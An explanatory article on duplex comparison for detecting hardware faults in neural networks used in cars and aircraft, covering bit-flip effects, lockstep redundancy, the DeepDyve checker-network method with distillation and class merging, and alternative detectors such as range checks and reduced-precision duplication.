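# Duplex comparison of neural networks in safety-critical systems, and the problem of telling which output is wrong

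## Why a second network is run beside the first

Duplex comparison detects errors in a computer by running two channels on the same task and comparing their outputs. A channel is a program together with the hardware that runs it. Engineers use the method in processors for cars, aircraft and spacecraft. When a neural network performs the task, the first channel runs a full-accuracy main network, whose output the system normally uses, and the second runs the same input through a checker network that requires less computation.

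Each layer of a neural network multiplies incoming numbers by weights, which are numbers fixed during training and held in memory, and adds up the products. A network that classifies images ends with one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. That output can be wrong because of a hardware fault, a physical disturbance or defect that corrupts stored values or calculations. It can also be a misprediction, an error that occurs even though the hardware works correctly, because the network has learned its task imperfectly.

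Hardware faults occur in service. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down for four or five seconds without a command. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, Airbus ruled out every explanation it tested except a high-energy particle flipping a bit in a flight-control computer, and recalled about 6,000 aircraft. The official investigation was still open when Daniels, an avionics software engineer, reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). He guesses that a software update had added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check. The computer was a conventional one, but the memory chips that hold a neural network's weights are open to the same disturbance.

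### From a flipped bit to a wrong class

Networks for small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which the hardware multiplies by a scale factor to recover the approximate real value. With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.03 is stored as the integer 3, or 00000011 in binary. *SANAI* (2026), a study of protection for stored weights, explains that a flip in bit *j*, counting from 0 at the right, changes the integer by 2^*j*. A flip in bit 0 turns 3 into 2, and the weight moves harmlessly from 0.03 to 0.02. A flip in bit 6 turns 3 into 67, and the weight becomes 0.67, more than twenty times too large. Bit 7 carries the sign, and flipping it moves the weight by half its range, here to −1.25.

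With bit 6 flipped, an input of 2.0 to that weight gives a product of 1.34 instead of 0.06, so the sum that contains it is 1.28 too high. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the hardware applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one bad weight distorts a whole map of outputs. The next layer mixes that map into its own outputs, and the error then reaches the class scores. If a fault-free network scores a photograph of a Stop sign 6.2 for Stop and 5.1 for Yield, and the error shifts those scores to 5.0 and 5.6, the faulty network outputs Yield.

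The disturbance usually dies out before it changes the final output. Many layers replace negative sums with zero, which erases an error in any sum that stays negative, and a small shift in the scores leaves their order unchanged. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collected estimates of how often a single transient error injected into a calculation changes the final output. The probability was 0.001 for a traffic-sign network and about 0.016 for an older image classifier running in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The studies used different injection methods, so these figures give only a rough range.

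The same researchers found that the number format matters more than the choice of network. In floating-point numbers, most of the harmful errors come from flips in the high bits of the exponent, especially flips from 0 to 1. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 produces about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Errors in later layers also changed the output more often in two of the networks they tested, whose early layers include a normalising step that reduces extreme values.

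Random errors do little harm on average, but errors an attacker chooses can do much more. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the checker network in its present form, cites an attack that cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 68.9% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits.

 ResNet-18 has 18 layers, and the attacked version held its weights as integers, a format that withstands faults comparatively well.

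Treating a fault as a single flipped bit is also a simplification. It describes a disturbed memory cell reasonably well, but a fault in the arithmetic circuits can corrupt many bits of a result at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. Single-bit flips were a minority of the corrupted results. Others were zero, infinity or not a valid number.

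A misprediction can produce the same output as the flipped bit. If snow covers part of the Stop sign, a network with every weight intact might compute 5.0 for Stop and 5.6 for Yield, the same scores as before. A healthy chip running the same network would output Stop in the flipped-bit case but Yield again in the snow case. An exact copy of the main network can therefore expose a hardware fault but never a misprediction.

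Road-vehicle standards divide the two problems in the same way. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) assigns random hardware faults to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, and perception failures that occur without such faults to ISO 21448.

### Fault, error and failure

The words failure, error and fault have distinct meanings in this field. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In the example, the flipped bit is a fault that lies dormant until the network reads the weight. The inflated sum is then the error, and the output Yield is the failure. Many errors never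 become failures, as the low probabilities above show. Not every paper follows these definitions, and *DeepDyve* uses all three words interchangeably for faults that change the output class.

Experiments on hardware faults usually treat the network's own fault-free output as correct, regardless of what the image actually shows. Both *DeepDyve* and Li, Hari and colleagues count a failure when the top class differs from the one the same network produces without the fault. Under this definition, a flipped bit that corrected a misprediction would count as a failure, while a misprediction made without a fault would not. Figures for fault coverage, the share of fault-caused wrong outputs that a comparison detects, rely on the same definition.

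Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as a particle disturbing one multiplication, is gone when the hardware repeats the calculation. A persistent fault remains until repaired. A flipped bit in a stored weight is persistent in this sense because, although the memory cell is undamaged, every later calculation uses the wrong value until the system writes the correct one back. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing networks among chips, instead classes such flips as transient because they destroy nothing, and reserves "permanent" for defects such as a bit stuck at one value. The difference in duration matters in practice because repeating a calculation corrects a disturbed multiplication but not a corrupted weight.

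### Lockstep and diverse redundancy

The standard protection in processors is dual modular redundancy, in which two copies of a component do the same work and a circuit compares the results. In its usual form, lockstep, two identical processor cores execute the same instructions. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source version. The second core receives copies of the first core's inputs two or three clock cycles later, so the hardware delays the first core's outputs by the same amount before comparing them with the second's. If the outputs match, one copy goes to the rest of the chip, which interacts with the pair as a single core. If they differ, the comparison circuit raises an alarm, and software must handle the error.

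Running one core a few cycles behind the other guards against common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both channels wrong together. For example, a dip in the supply voltage can affect both cores at once. If they were in identical electrical states, both could produce the same wrong number, and the comparison would miss the error. With the delay, the cores are executing different steps when the dip occurs, so it is likely to cause different errors, or an error in only one core, and the comparison detects the mismatch.

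The ISO 26262 standard grades functions by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (highest risk). *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard asks for sufficiently independent redundancy at levels C and D, because a single random hardware fault must not lead to a hazard. Identical copies cannot meet this requirement if one fault can corrupt both in the same way. Engineers call redundancy that avoids this problem diverse, but the standard gives no explicit method for measuring diversity, and safety experts generally judge it qualitatively.

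Staggering two identical cores gives them different states, but if they run the same program, both will make any mistake the program contains. *SafeDSE* (2026), which catalogues safety architectures, lists replication for random hardware faults and diverse redundancy for systematic faults, which are built into a design. A checker network with its own weights provides some of this design diversity, though two networks trained on the same data may still make the same mistakes.

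In a car with an attentive driver, a small ASIL-D processor can monitor the less rigorously protected GPU that runs the neural networks, and hand control to the driver if the GPU fails. A driverless car may have nobody to take over, so Alcaide and colleagues conclude that the GPU's own calculations must meet ASIL-D.

### Failures in time

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Papers on faults in neural networks commonly quote a limit of 10 FIT for road vehicles, or one failure per 100 million hours. A single car would have to run continuously for about 11,400 years to reach 100 million hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would run for 365 million hours a year and have three or four failures in that time at 10 FIT.

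*DeepDyve* attributes the 10 FIT limit to ISO 26262, and Li, Hari and colleagues apply it to the whole chip that runs the network, so the neural-network accelerator may account for only a fraction of it. In *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft*, Qiu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same ceiling for ASIL-D, borrowing it for drones and air taxis because these have no standard of their own. The chipmaker Renesas describes under 10 FIT as a target for an entire electrical and electronic system, and Infineon, another chipmaker, explains that the standard evaluates the remaining risk that random hardware failures will violate a safety goal. The figure therefore limits dangerous failures across a whole system, so a chip is allowed only part of it and harmless faults do not count toward it.

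The rate of wrong outputs is the rate of transient faults multiplied by the probability that a fault changes the network's output. If transient faults occur in a chip's calculations at 2,000 FIT and one in a thousand changes the output, wrong outputs occur at 2 FIT. If the probability is 0.016, the rate is 32 FIT, which exceeds the budget for the whole system. Li, Hari and colleagues found that the accelerators in their original study exceeded this budget without added protection.

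Memory presents a similar problem. Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits with the data, can repair a single flip, but one particle may upset several neighbouring cells at once, causing more errors than the code can repair. Qiu and colleagues calculated the rate of such multiple upsets from muons, the most abundant charged particles near sea level. A system with 1 megabyte of memory could stay within 10 FIT on a suitably resistant type of transistor. One with 1 gigabyte exceeded that limit even on the most resistant type they considered, so they call for redundancy or other hardening. They count every multiple upset as a failure, which overstates the failure rate of a network that tolerates most errors, but they also leave out neutrons and other particles. The upset probabilities themselves are quite uncertain.

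### What full duplication costs

Running the main network twice would apply the lockstep principle directly. Duplicating a processor core that handles braking requires a second small core, but duplicating a large network means repeating what may be the most demanding calculation in the vehicle. Alcaide and colleagues describe a choice between two GPUs, which double the hardware cost, and a GPU with a different accelerator, which nearly doubles the cost of design and verification.

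Duplicating work on a single accelerator still takes up processing capacity. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for satellites, splits an array of arithmetic units into halves that can either duplicate each other's work for safety or work in parallel for speed. The operator can switch between these modes but cannot get the full benefit of both at once. Partial copying also adds computation. *DeepDyve* cites an earlier replication method that added 40% to the computation and, on a standard set of small images, detected 60% of the wrong outputs caused by faults.

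### The parts of a duplex system

Using a smaller network as the checker reduces the extra computation. The idea comes from processor design, where a simple core can verify the results of a complex one. *DeepDyve* applies it to neural networks and reports removing up to 90% of the risk from faults for about 10% more computation. Risk here weights each wrong output by its consequences. Mistaking a Yield sign for a Stop sign causes an unnecessary halt, while mistaking a Stop sign for a Yield sign can send a car into crossing traffic.

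The system has a main network, a checker network, a comparator that checks whether their outputs count as the same, and a response to disagreement. Suppose both networks process a camera image of a Stop sign and output Stop. The comparator lets the main network's output through. On the next image, a particle disturbs a calculation in the main network, which outputs Yield while the checker outputs Stop, so the comparator flags a disagreement. *DeepDyve* runs the main network again and accepts the second result, whether or not it matches the checker's. Because the fault was transient, the second run gives Stop. Other systems may instead enter a safe state, for example by stopping a train.

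Safety engineers call the general arrangement "heterogeneous duplex redundancy". *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam, 2020) lists it among the standard safety patterns, along with triple redundancy, which adds a third channel and a vote.

Replacing the exact copy with a smaller network changes what a disagreement means. Two healthy lockstep cores always produce the same result, so any mismatch points to a fault, but healthy networks with different weights sometimes disagree. Given a faded Stop sign, the main network may correctly output Stop while the checker outputs Yield, and the comparator then raises a false alarm even though nothing is faulty. A fault in the checker's hardware could produce the same pair of outputs. Comparison alone can show that the outputs differ, but not which one is wrong.

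False alarms also add computation, since *DeepDyve* reruns the main network after each one. A checker 5% of the main network's size that disagrees with it on 8% of fault-free images adds about 13% to the computation. A checker 1% of the size that disagrees on 20% adds about 21%, so the smallest checker does not necessarily add the least computation.

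## A smaller network trained to imitate the main one

To keep false alarms rare, a checker network must agree with the main network on nearly every fault-free input. In *DeepDyve*, Li and colleagues narrow every layer of the main network's architecture and train the resulting network to reproduce the main network's outputs. They pick the width that gives the lowest total computation. If the task is still too hard for a network that small, they simplify it by merging classes.

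*An Approximation-based Fault Detection Scheme for Image Processing Applications*, by Biasielli, Cassano and Miele, describes a similar substitution in software that outputs images. Ordinary duplication discards the output if the two copies' images differ by even one pixel. The scheme replaces one copy with a faster approximation, so the images no longer match exactly, and uses a neural network to judge whether the result is still usable. The DeepDyve comparator only has to check whether two classes match, because a classifier outputs a single class.

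### Making the network narrower

A convolutional layer turns a stack of input maps into a stack of output maps. DeepDyve multiplies the number of maps in each layer by the same factor, the width multiplier α. At α = 0.1, a layer with 100 output maps is reduced to 10.

Multiplying the number of maps in each layer by α reduces computation and storage to about α² of the original. Every output map depends on every input map, so the number of multiplications is proportional to the number of input maps times the number of output maps, and both are multiplied by α. For example, a layer with 100 input maps, 100 output maps and a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each pair holds 90,000 weights. At α = 0.1 it holds 10 × 10 × 9 = 900. The first and last layers shrink less because the numbers of image colours and output classes are fixed, but these layers account for little of the computation in most image networks.

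Narrowing a network reduces its size much more than its accuracy. Li and colleagues shrank a ten-layer traffic-sign network that was 97.54% accurate and took up 1.23 megabytes at full width. At half width (α = 0.5), it was 96.20% accurate and took up 0.31 megabytes. At α = 0.3, it was 95.75% accurate and took up 0.12 megabytes. Small networks can classify most images correctly, and the extra width of a large one helps mainly with difficult images.

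### Training it to copy the main network

How often two networks agree depends on their accuracy and on whether they make the same mistakes. Two networks that are each right on 80% of images could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them. To increase agreement, Li and colleagues use knowledge distillation, a training method in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" as well as from the correct labels.

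A classifier converts its scores into probabilities before training compares them with a target. If *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i*, the probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. In the earlier example the main network scored a photograph 6.2 for Stop and 5.1 for Yield. With only those two classes and *T* = 1, the probabilities are 75% and 25%. At *T* = 4 they are 57% and 43%. The higher temperature makes the runner-up more prominent, so the checker learns that the main network finds this sign similar to a Yield sign, which the label "Stop" does not convey.

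Training adjusts the checker's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. The distillation loss has a copying term and a label term:

*L* = λ*T*² × CE(main network's softened probabilities, checker's softened probabilities) + (1 − λ) × CE(true label, checker's probabilities)

CE is cross-entropy, which for a given target is lowest when the checker's probabilities match it. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances copying the main network against predicting the correct label. Softening shrinks the copying term's effect on the checker's weights by a factor of roughly *T*², so the term is multiplied by *T*² to compensate.

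The two terms conflict when the main network is wrong. Suppose the main network's weights are all intact, but it outputs Yield for the snow-covered Stop sign. The copying term falls as the checker moves towards Yield, and the label term falls as it moves towards Stop. Li and colleagues want the checker to output Yield here. If it output Stop, the system would rerun the main network and get Yield again, which would add computation without correcting the error.

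*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between the imitation error, which is the gap between student and teacher, and the true error, which is the gap between the student and the function both should have learned. It analyses cases in which the imitation error falls while the true error stalls. Someone who wants a small, accurate network would count this as a failure of distillation, but a fault checker's rate of false alarms depends on the imitation error rather than the true error.

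### How much distillation improves agreement

Distillation may raise agreement between student and teacher less than its name suggests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks to measure how closely students follow their teachers. They compared distilled students with two control groups, one trained on labels alone and one whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability and so provided no information. In their main experiments, the students had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, so lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to copy it.

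On photographs of house numbers, students that learned mostly from the teacher disagreed with it on 4.2% of test images, compared with 4.5% for networks that learned only from labels. The best uninformative control also disagreed on 4.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, distillation reduced disagreement only from 15.3% to 15.1%. The effect was larger on recordings of spoken commands, where disagreement fell from 14.4% to 11.4%.

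The result on Tiny-ImageNet changed when the researchers trained the teacher on randomly altered images. The original teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its outputs gave the student little information beyond the labels. The new teacher classified only 84% of its training images correctly but did better on the test images. With this teacher, distillation cut disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. Most of the improvement came on images the teacher got wrong, where the students' agreement with it rose by about 12 percentage points. Agreement rose much less on images the teacher got right.

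Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this copying of mistakes as a safety concern, since a student network may inherit harmful behaviour. In a checker, the copying reduces false alarms but makes the checker even less useful for detecting mispredictions.

Their findings may also explain why the checkers in *DeepDyve* agreed with the main networks on almost 100% of the training images but, for the harder datasets, on a much smaller share of the test images. If a main network makes hardly any errors on its training images, the checker gets few examples of errors to copy. Altering the images during distillation might supply more. A lower temperature might also help, because Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising it weakened the copying. *DeepDyve* did not compare its checkers with ones trained on labels alone, so its results do not show how much of the agreement came from distillation.

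### Choosing the width

The extra computation is the checker's own cost, α² of the main network's, plus the cost of the reruns. If *f*(α) is the consistency at width α, reruns happen on a share 1 − *f*(α) of fault-free images. Faults are so rare that the reruns they cause add almost nothing. The extra computation O(C), as a fraction of one run of the main network, is therefore

O(C) = α² + 1 − *f*(α)

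Consistency rises quickly as a very narrow checker gets wider, then levels off. Li and colleagues approximate it by

*f*(α) = *b* − *a*/α

where *b* is the level that consistency approaches and *a* measures how sharply it drops in narrow networks. Designers find both numbers by training several checkers of different widths and fitting the curve. Substituting it into the cost gives

O(C) = α² + *a*/α + 1 − *b*

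A wider checker raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, 2α − *a*/α², equals zero. That gives α³ = *a*/2, or

α = (*a*/2)^(1/3)

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the fit gave *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0.94. The best width is then the cube root of 0.0015, or about 0.11. The formula gives these costs at that width and on either side of it:

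| Width α | Checker | Reruns | Total extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.11 | 1.3% | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.30 | 9.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |

The checker that Li and colleagues built agreed with the main network on 91.62% of test images and added 9.18% to the computation, close to the prediction. Reruns accounted for 8.38 points of this and the checker itself for only 0.8, so shrinking it further would save almost nothing. The disagreement that remains even at large widths, 1 − *b*, accounts for 6 points, and only better training or an easier task could reduce it.

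The curve is an empirical fit for narrow checkers, and it is not always so accurate. For traffic signs, the published curve predicts a consistency of about 95% at its best width, but the measured figure was 98.75%. The formula also minimises only computation and has no term for missed faults, so a designer who cares more about detection than computation might reasonably choose a wider checker than it recommends.

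### Weighting wrong outputs by risk

Fault coverage treats all wrong outputs alike. If faults turn class *i* into class *j* in *T*ᵢⱼ cases, and the comparison detects *D*ᵢⱼ of them, coverage is the sum of all the *D*ᵢⱼ divided by the sum of all the *T*ᵢⱼ. Li and colleagues multiply each count by an impact *I*ᵢⱼ, which expresses how harmful that particular confusion would be:

weighted coverage = Σ *D*ᵢⱼ*I*ᵢⱼ / Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*I*ᵢⱼ

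Suppose faults turn Yield into Stop 60 times and the comparison detects 30 of those errors. Faults also turn Stop into Yield 40 times, and the comparison detects 38. Plain coverage is 68 out of 100, or 68%. If the designer assigns an impact of 1 to an unnecessary halt and 100 to a missed Stop sign, the same checker's weighted coverage is (30 + 3,800) / (60 + 4,000), or about 94%.

The result depends heavily on the chosen impacts, which Li and colleagues leave to whoever analyses the risks of a given application. They used two schemes in their experiments. One gave every error the same impact. The other gave an impact of 1 to the quarter of classes with the lowest precision, those whose labels are least often right when the main network outputs them, and 100 to the rest. They reason that a system should not rely on an untrustworthy class. The second scheme is convenient for an experiment,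 but it has no direct connection with harm. A network might recognise pedestrians in the dark very poorly, but that would not justify giving them a low impact.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). The main networks were large for these tasks, with 34 to 152 layers, and stored their weights as 8-bit integers. In each random-fault trial, the researchers flipped random bits in the main network and passed one random image through it. They also ran the Bit-Flip Attack, which searches for the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

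The table gives the results for random flips with no classes merged. The extra computation counts multiplications and additions, averaged over all images.

| Dataset | Consistency | Extra computation | Coverage, equal impacts | Weighted coverage, unequal impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (43 classes) | 98.75% | 2.68% | 98.15% | 98.46% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.62% | 9.18% | 75.90% | 86.94% |
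| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 79.19% | 36.91% | 78.03% | 76.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.82% | 27.48% | 74.33% | 67.29% |

Coverage on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly low given how often the networks agree. The comparison misses a fault only if the checker outputs the same wrong class as the faulty main network. Because the fault changed the main network's output, the checker must also disagree with the healthy main network on that image. The two healthy networks disagreed on only 8.4% of all images, but the comparison missed 24.1% of fault-caused errors. Faults must therefore have changed the output more often on images where the checker already disagreed with the healthy main network.

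This pattern is plausible because both problems affect borderline images. If the main network scores dog only slightly above cat, a small disturbance can reverse the order, and a smaller network may well have put cat first anyway. Fault injection supports this explanation. Over four million trials on CIFAR-10, faults confused dogs and cats more than any other pair, and the pattern was similar across different network architectures. Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends more on the task than on the network. In their introduction, they estimated that coverage would roughly equal the checker's accuracy, assuming that errors were spread evenly over the classes.

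The Bit-Flip Attack was easier to detect than random flips. With equal impacts and slightly simplified checkers, coverage ranged from 97.85% on CIFAR-10 to 99.98% on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack changed values inside the network more than random flips did, so the resulting outputs were presumably less often near misses that a checker would also make.

The figures for random flips are not as precise as the number of decimal places implies. *DeepDyve* gives a second set of results, for what appear to be the same checkers after merging, and these differ from the first by up to eight percentage points. For example, coverage with equal impacts is 94.93% instead of 98.15% on GTSRB, and 80.79% instead of 74.33% on CIFAR-100.

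### Merging classes

False alarms are the main drawback on CIFAR-10, and many involve pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues therefore merge some of the checker's classes. If the checker outputs "pet" for both dogs and cats, the comparator accepts either answer from the main network, so a mix-up between the two by either network no longer raises an alarm.

The comparison can then no longer detect a fault that changes the output from dog to cat. For traffic signs, a checker with a single class for all speed limits would raise fewer false alarms, but it would accept a faulty output of 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

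The method estimates two things for each pair of classes to decide which to merge. Fault-injection trials give the probability that a fault turns one class into the other, and multiplying this probability by the impact of the error gives the risk that merging would leave undetected. Fault-free runs show how often the two networks disagree about the pair, and so how many reruns merging would avoid. The algorithm merges the pair with the lowest risk. When pairs tie, as many do, often because no fault in the trials confused them, it picks the one that avoids the most reruns. It then adds up the figures for the merged classes and repeats until two groups remain. The designer tests the checkers produced along the way with further fault injection and chooses one.

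With unequal impacts, the chosen checkers performed as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Extra computation | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 → 23 | 2.68% → 1.94% | 98.46% → 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 → 8 | 9.18% → 6.88% | 86.94% → 86.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 → 186 | 36.91% → 35.56% | 76.40% → 75.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 → 83 | 27.48% → 24.02% | 67.29% → 66.92% |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, merging removed about a quarter of the extra computation for less than one point of weighted coverage. The loss looks small because weighted coverage gives little weight to errors with low assigned impacts. With the eight-class checker, the comparison missed 43% of all fault-caused errors on CIFAR-10, against 24% with the nine-class checker chosen under equal impacts. On GTSRB it missed 17% instead of 5%. Under equal impacts, merging on CIFAR-10 reduced the extra computation only from 9.18%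 to 9.11%. The method therefore saves computation mainly by leaving undetected the errors that the designer has rated unimportant, and a mistake in the impact table would leave dangerous errors unprotected.

### Does the headline figure hold?

*DeepDyve* claims a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation. The traffic-sign results are better, with 98% weighted coverage for 2% more computation. On CIFAR-10, weighted coverage under unequal impacts is close to the claim, at 86% for 7% more computation, but under equal impacts it is only 76% for 9% more.

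The claim does not hold on the two datasets with the most classes. Even after merging, coverage was 67% to 74% on CIFAR-100 with 24% to 27% more computation, and 75% to 78% on Tiny-ImageNet with 36% to 37% more. The main networks were only 80% and 85% accurate on these tasks, respectively, and the checkers disagreed with them on more than a fifth of fault-free images. The checker alone also needed more computation on Tiny-ImageNet, adding about 16% compared with 3% on CIFAR-100, calculated by subtracting the reruns from the total added computation before merging.

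Li and colleagues did reach the headline figures on CIFAR-100 in a separate case study. They set the impact of the 75 least precise classes to zero and had the comparator ignore disagreements about them. This reduced the extra computation from 27.48% to 16.17%, and merging reduced it further to 9.88%. Weighted coverage under random flips was 90.66%, but this figure included only the remaining 25 classes.

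They argue that a class deserves protection only when the main network recognises it accurately enough. This is partly reasonable, because preventing a few hardware-caused errors adds little safety if the main network is often wrong about the same objects even without a hardware fault. But a system that needs to recognise all 100 classes cannot use the case study as evidence that it would be 90% protected. It would first need a better main network, and a checker that could match it.

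### Comparison with range checks

A much simpler detector needs no second network. Before deployment, engineers record the smallest and largest activations (the numbers each layer passes on) over the training images. In operation, the system raises an alarm if a value falls outside that range plus a 10% margin. Li, Hari and colleagues proposed these range checks to detect faults that produce extreme values, and the checks need very little hardware.

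Li and colleagues compared range checks with their slightly simplified checkers under equal impacts. The table shows the share of fault-caused errors that each method detected:

| Dataset | Range check, random flips | Checker, random flips | Range check, targeted attack | Checker, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3.15% | 94.93% | 0.12% | 99.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.12% | 75.94% | 44.48% | 97.85% |
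| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.65% | 82.98% | 99.92% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.01% | 80.79% | 98.95% | 99.63% |

Range checks missed most random flips because 8-bit integers limit how far a single flip can move a weight. In the earlier example, a flip raised one sum by 1.28. If sums in that layer normally run up to 10, the faulty value can stay within the normal range, yet it may still reverse the order of two close scores at the output. The targeted attack sometimes produced values large enough for the range checks to detect, but on GTSRB the checks missed almost all of its errors.

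Li and colleagues did not test floating-point networks. The comparison would probably be less one-sided for those networks, because a flip in a high exponent bit can produce a value that any range check would detect.

The two methods also differ greatly in their false alarms. *DeepDyve* reports a false-positive rate of zero for the checker and up to 0.06% for range checks. The zero is measured on the system's final output, after the rerun has confirmed the main network's original answer. Before merging, the checker disagreed with the main network on between 1.25% (GTSRB) and 24.18% (CIFAR-100) of fault-free images. A system that could not do reruns would have to handle all these disagreements in some other way.

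### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent designs use the small extra network differently. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) feeds the main network's class scores, but not the image, into a small network that outputs only "error" or "no error". This approach relies on the scores for the losing classes also following a pattern. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, a flipped bit made a network classify a 5 as a 7. For real 7s, the digit 6 usually had the lowest score, but here it had one of the highest, and the rest of the scores resembled those for a 5.

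To train the detector, Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped single bits in the main network's parameters, recorded the resulting scores, and labelled each set of scores by whether the class had become wrong. The class was wrong in half the examples. Another quarter came from the healthy network, and the last quarter came from faults that had left the class unchanged, so that the detector would learn to ignore harmless faults. They also rescaled the scores so that the detector could not rely on extreme values alone.

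The detector increased the number of parameters by 0.3% to 1.1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it caught 92% of one network's errors and 95% of another's, with false alarms on 3% to 4% of correctly classified images. For three smaller networks on CIFAR-10, it caught 91% to 94% of the errors, with false alarms on 7% to 12% of correctly classified images.

These detection rates are higher than the 76% that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, but the tests were different. Cano-Páez and colleagues used a 16-bit format in which one flip can change a weight by 16 or more, far more than the size of most weights, and such errors are probably easier to recognise. They also left out every image that the healthy main network misclassified. In service, those images might well have unusual scores too and cause more false alarms.

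The detector uses only the main network's scores, so it cannot classify the image independently, whereas a checker that outputs Stop when the main network outputs Yield at least provides an alternative answer. The detector would also miss a fault that produced a typical set of scores for the wrong class.

Other designs save work by splitting the check into stages. *DOC* (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase method instead of running a full detection algorithm after every inference. *NAPER* (2025) describes a system that holds a base network together with redundant ones and stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If the weights are 3 and 5, the stored sum is 8. If a bit flip turns the 3 into 67, the new sum is 72, which no longer matches. The mismatch reveals a fault but not which network contains it, so the system then runs a second check on the affected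 layer.

The sum check covers two networks with one comparison. It examines weights instead of outputs, so a difficult image cannot cause a false alarm, but the check misses any arithmetic fault that leaves the stored weights intact.

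## A cheaper copy of the same network: lower precision or partial repetition

A separately trained checker has its own weights, so it sometimes disagrees with the main network when nothing is faulty. Another way to save computation is to use the main network's weights in a second channel that either calculates with fewer bits or repeats only the operations whose errors are most likely to matter. This copy makes nearly the same predictions as the original, including the wrong ones, so false alarms should be rarer. However, the comparison cannot detect errors smaller than the rounding difference, or errors in operations that both channels share.

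### One multiplication in 32 and 16 bits

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. The 32-bit format has 23 fraction bits, enough for about seven decimal digits, and the 16-bit format has 10, enough for about three.

Suppose the main channel multiplies a weight of 0.3 by an input of 1.7 in 32-bit arithmetic and gets 0.510000. The second channel rounds the same numbers to 16 bits, giving 0.30005 and 1.70020, and gets a rounded product of 0.510254. The channels differ by 0.05% even though neither is faulty. Each of the three roundings, two of the inputs and one of the result, can introduce an error of up to about 0.05%, so the comparator has to accept differences of up to about 0.15% to avoid false alarms.

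The table shows what happens if a fault flips one fraction bit in the main channel's result, counting from bit 0 at the low end:

| Flipped bit | Main channel's result | Difference from the 16-bit result | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510000 | 0.05% | Accepts |
| 7 | 0.510008 | 0.05% | Accepts |
| 14 | 0.510977 | 0.14% | Accepts |
| 15 | 0.508047 | 0.43% | Raises an alarm |
| 22 (highest) | 0.760000 | 33% | Raises an alarm |

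The comparator misses a flip in any of the lowest 15 bits and detects a flip in any of the other 17, which include the exponent and the sign. The errors it misses change this product by less than 0.2%.

Subtraction can make the rounding difference much larger relative to the result. If the next step subtracts 0.5 from both products, the 32-bit channel gets 0.010000 and the 16-bit channel gets 0.010254. The gap is still 0.000254, but it is now 2.5% of the result, so a comparator with a tolerance of 0.15% would raise a false alarm.

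### Reduced-precision duplication on a GPU

dos Santos, Brandalero and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Precision DWC*, applied this idea to NVIDIA's Volta GPUs, where DWC stands for duplication with comparison. These chips have separate circuits for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, with two 32-bit units for every 64-bit unit. A program that calculates in 64 bits leaves many of the 32-bit units idle, and the researchers used them to run the copy. All their duplication tests paired a 64-bit original with a 32-bit copy, although the same method could pair other formats.

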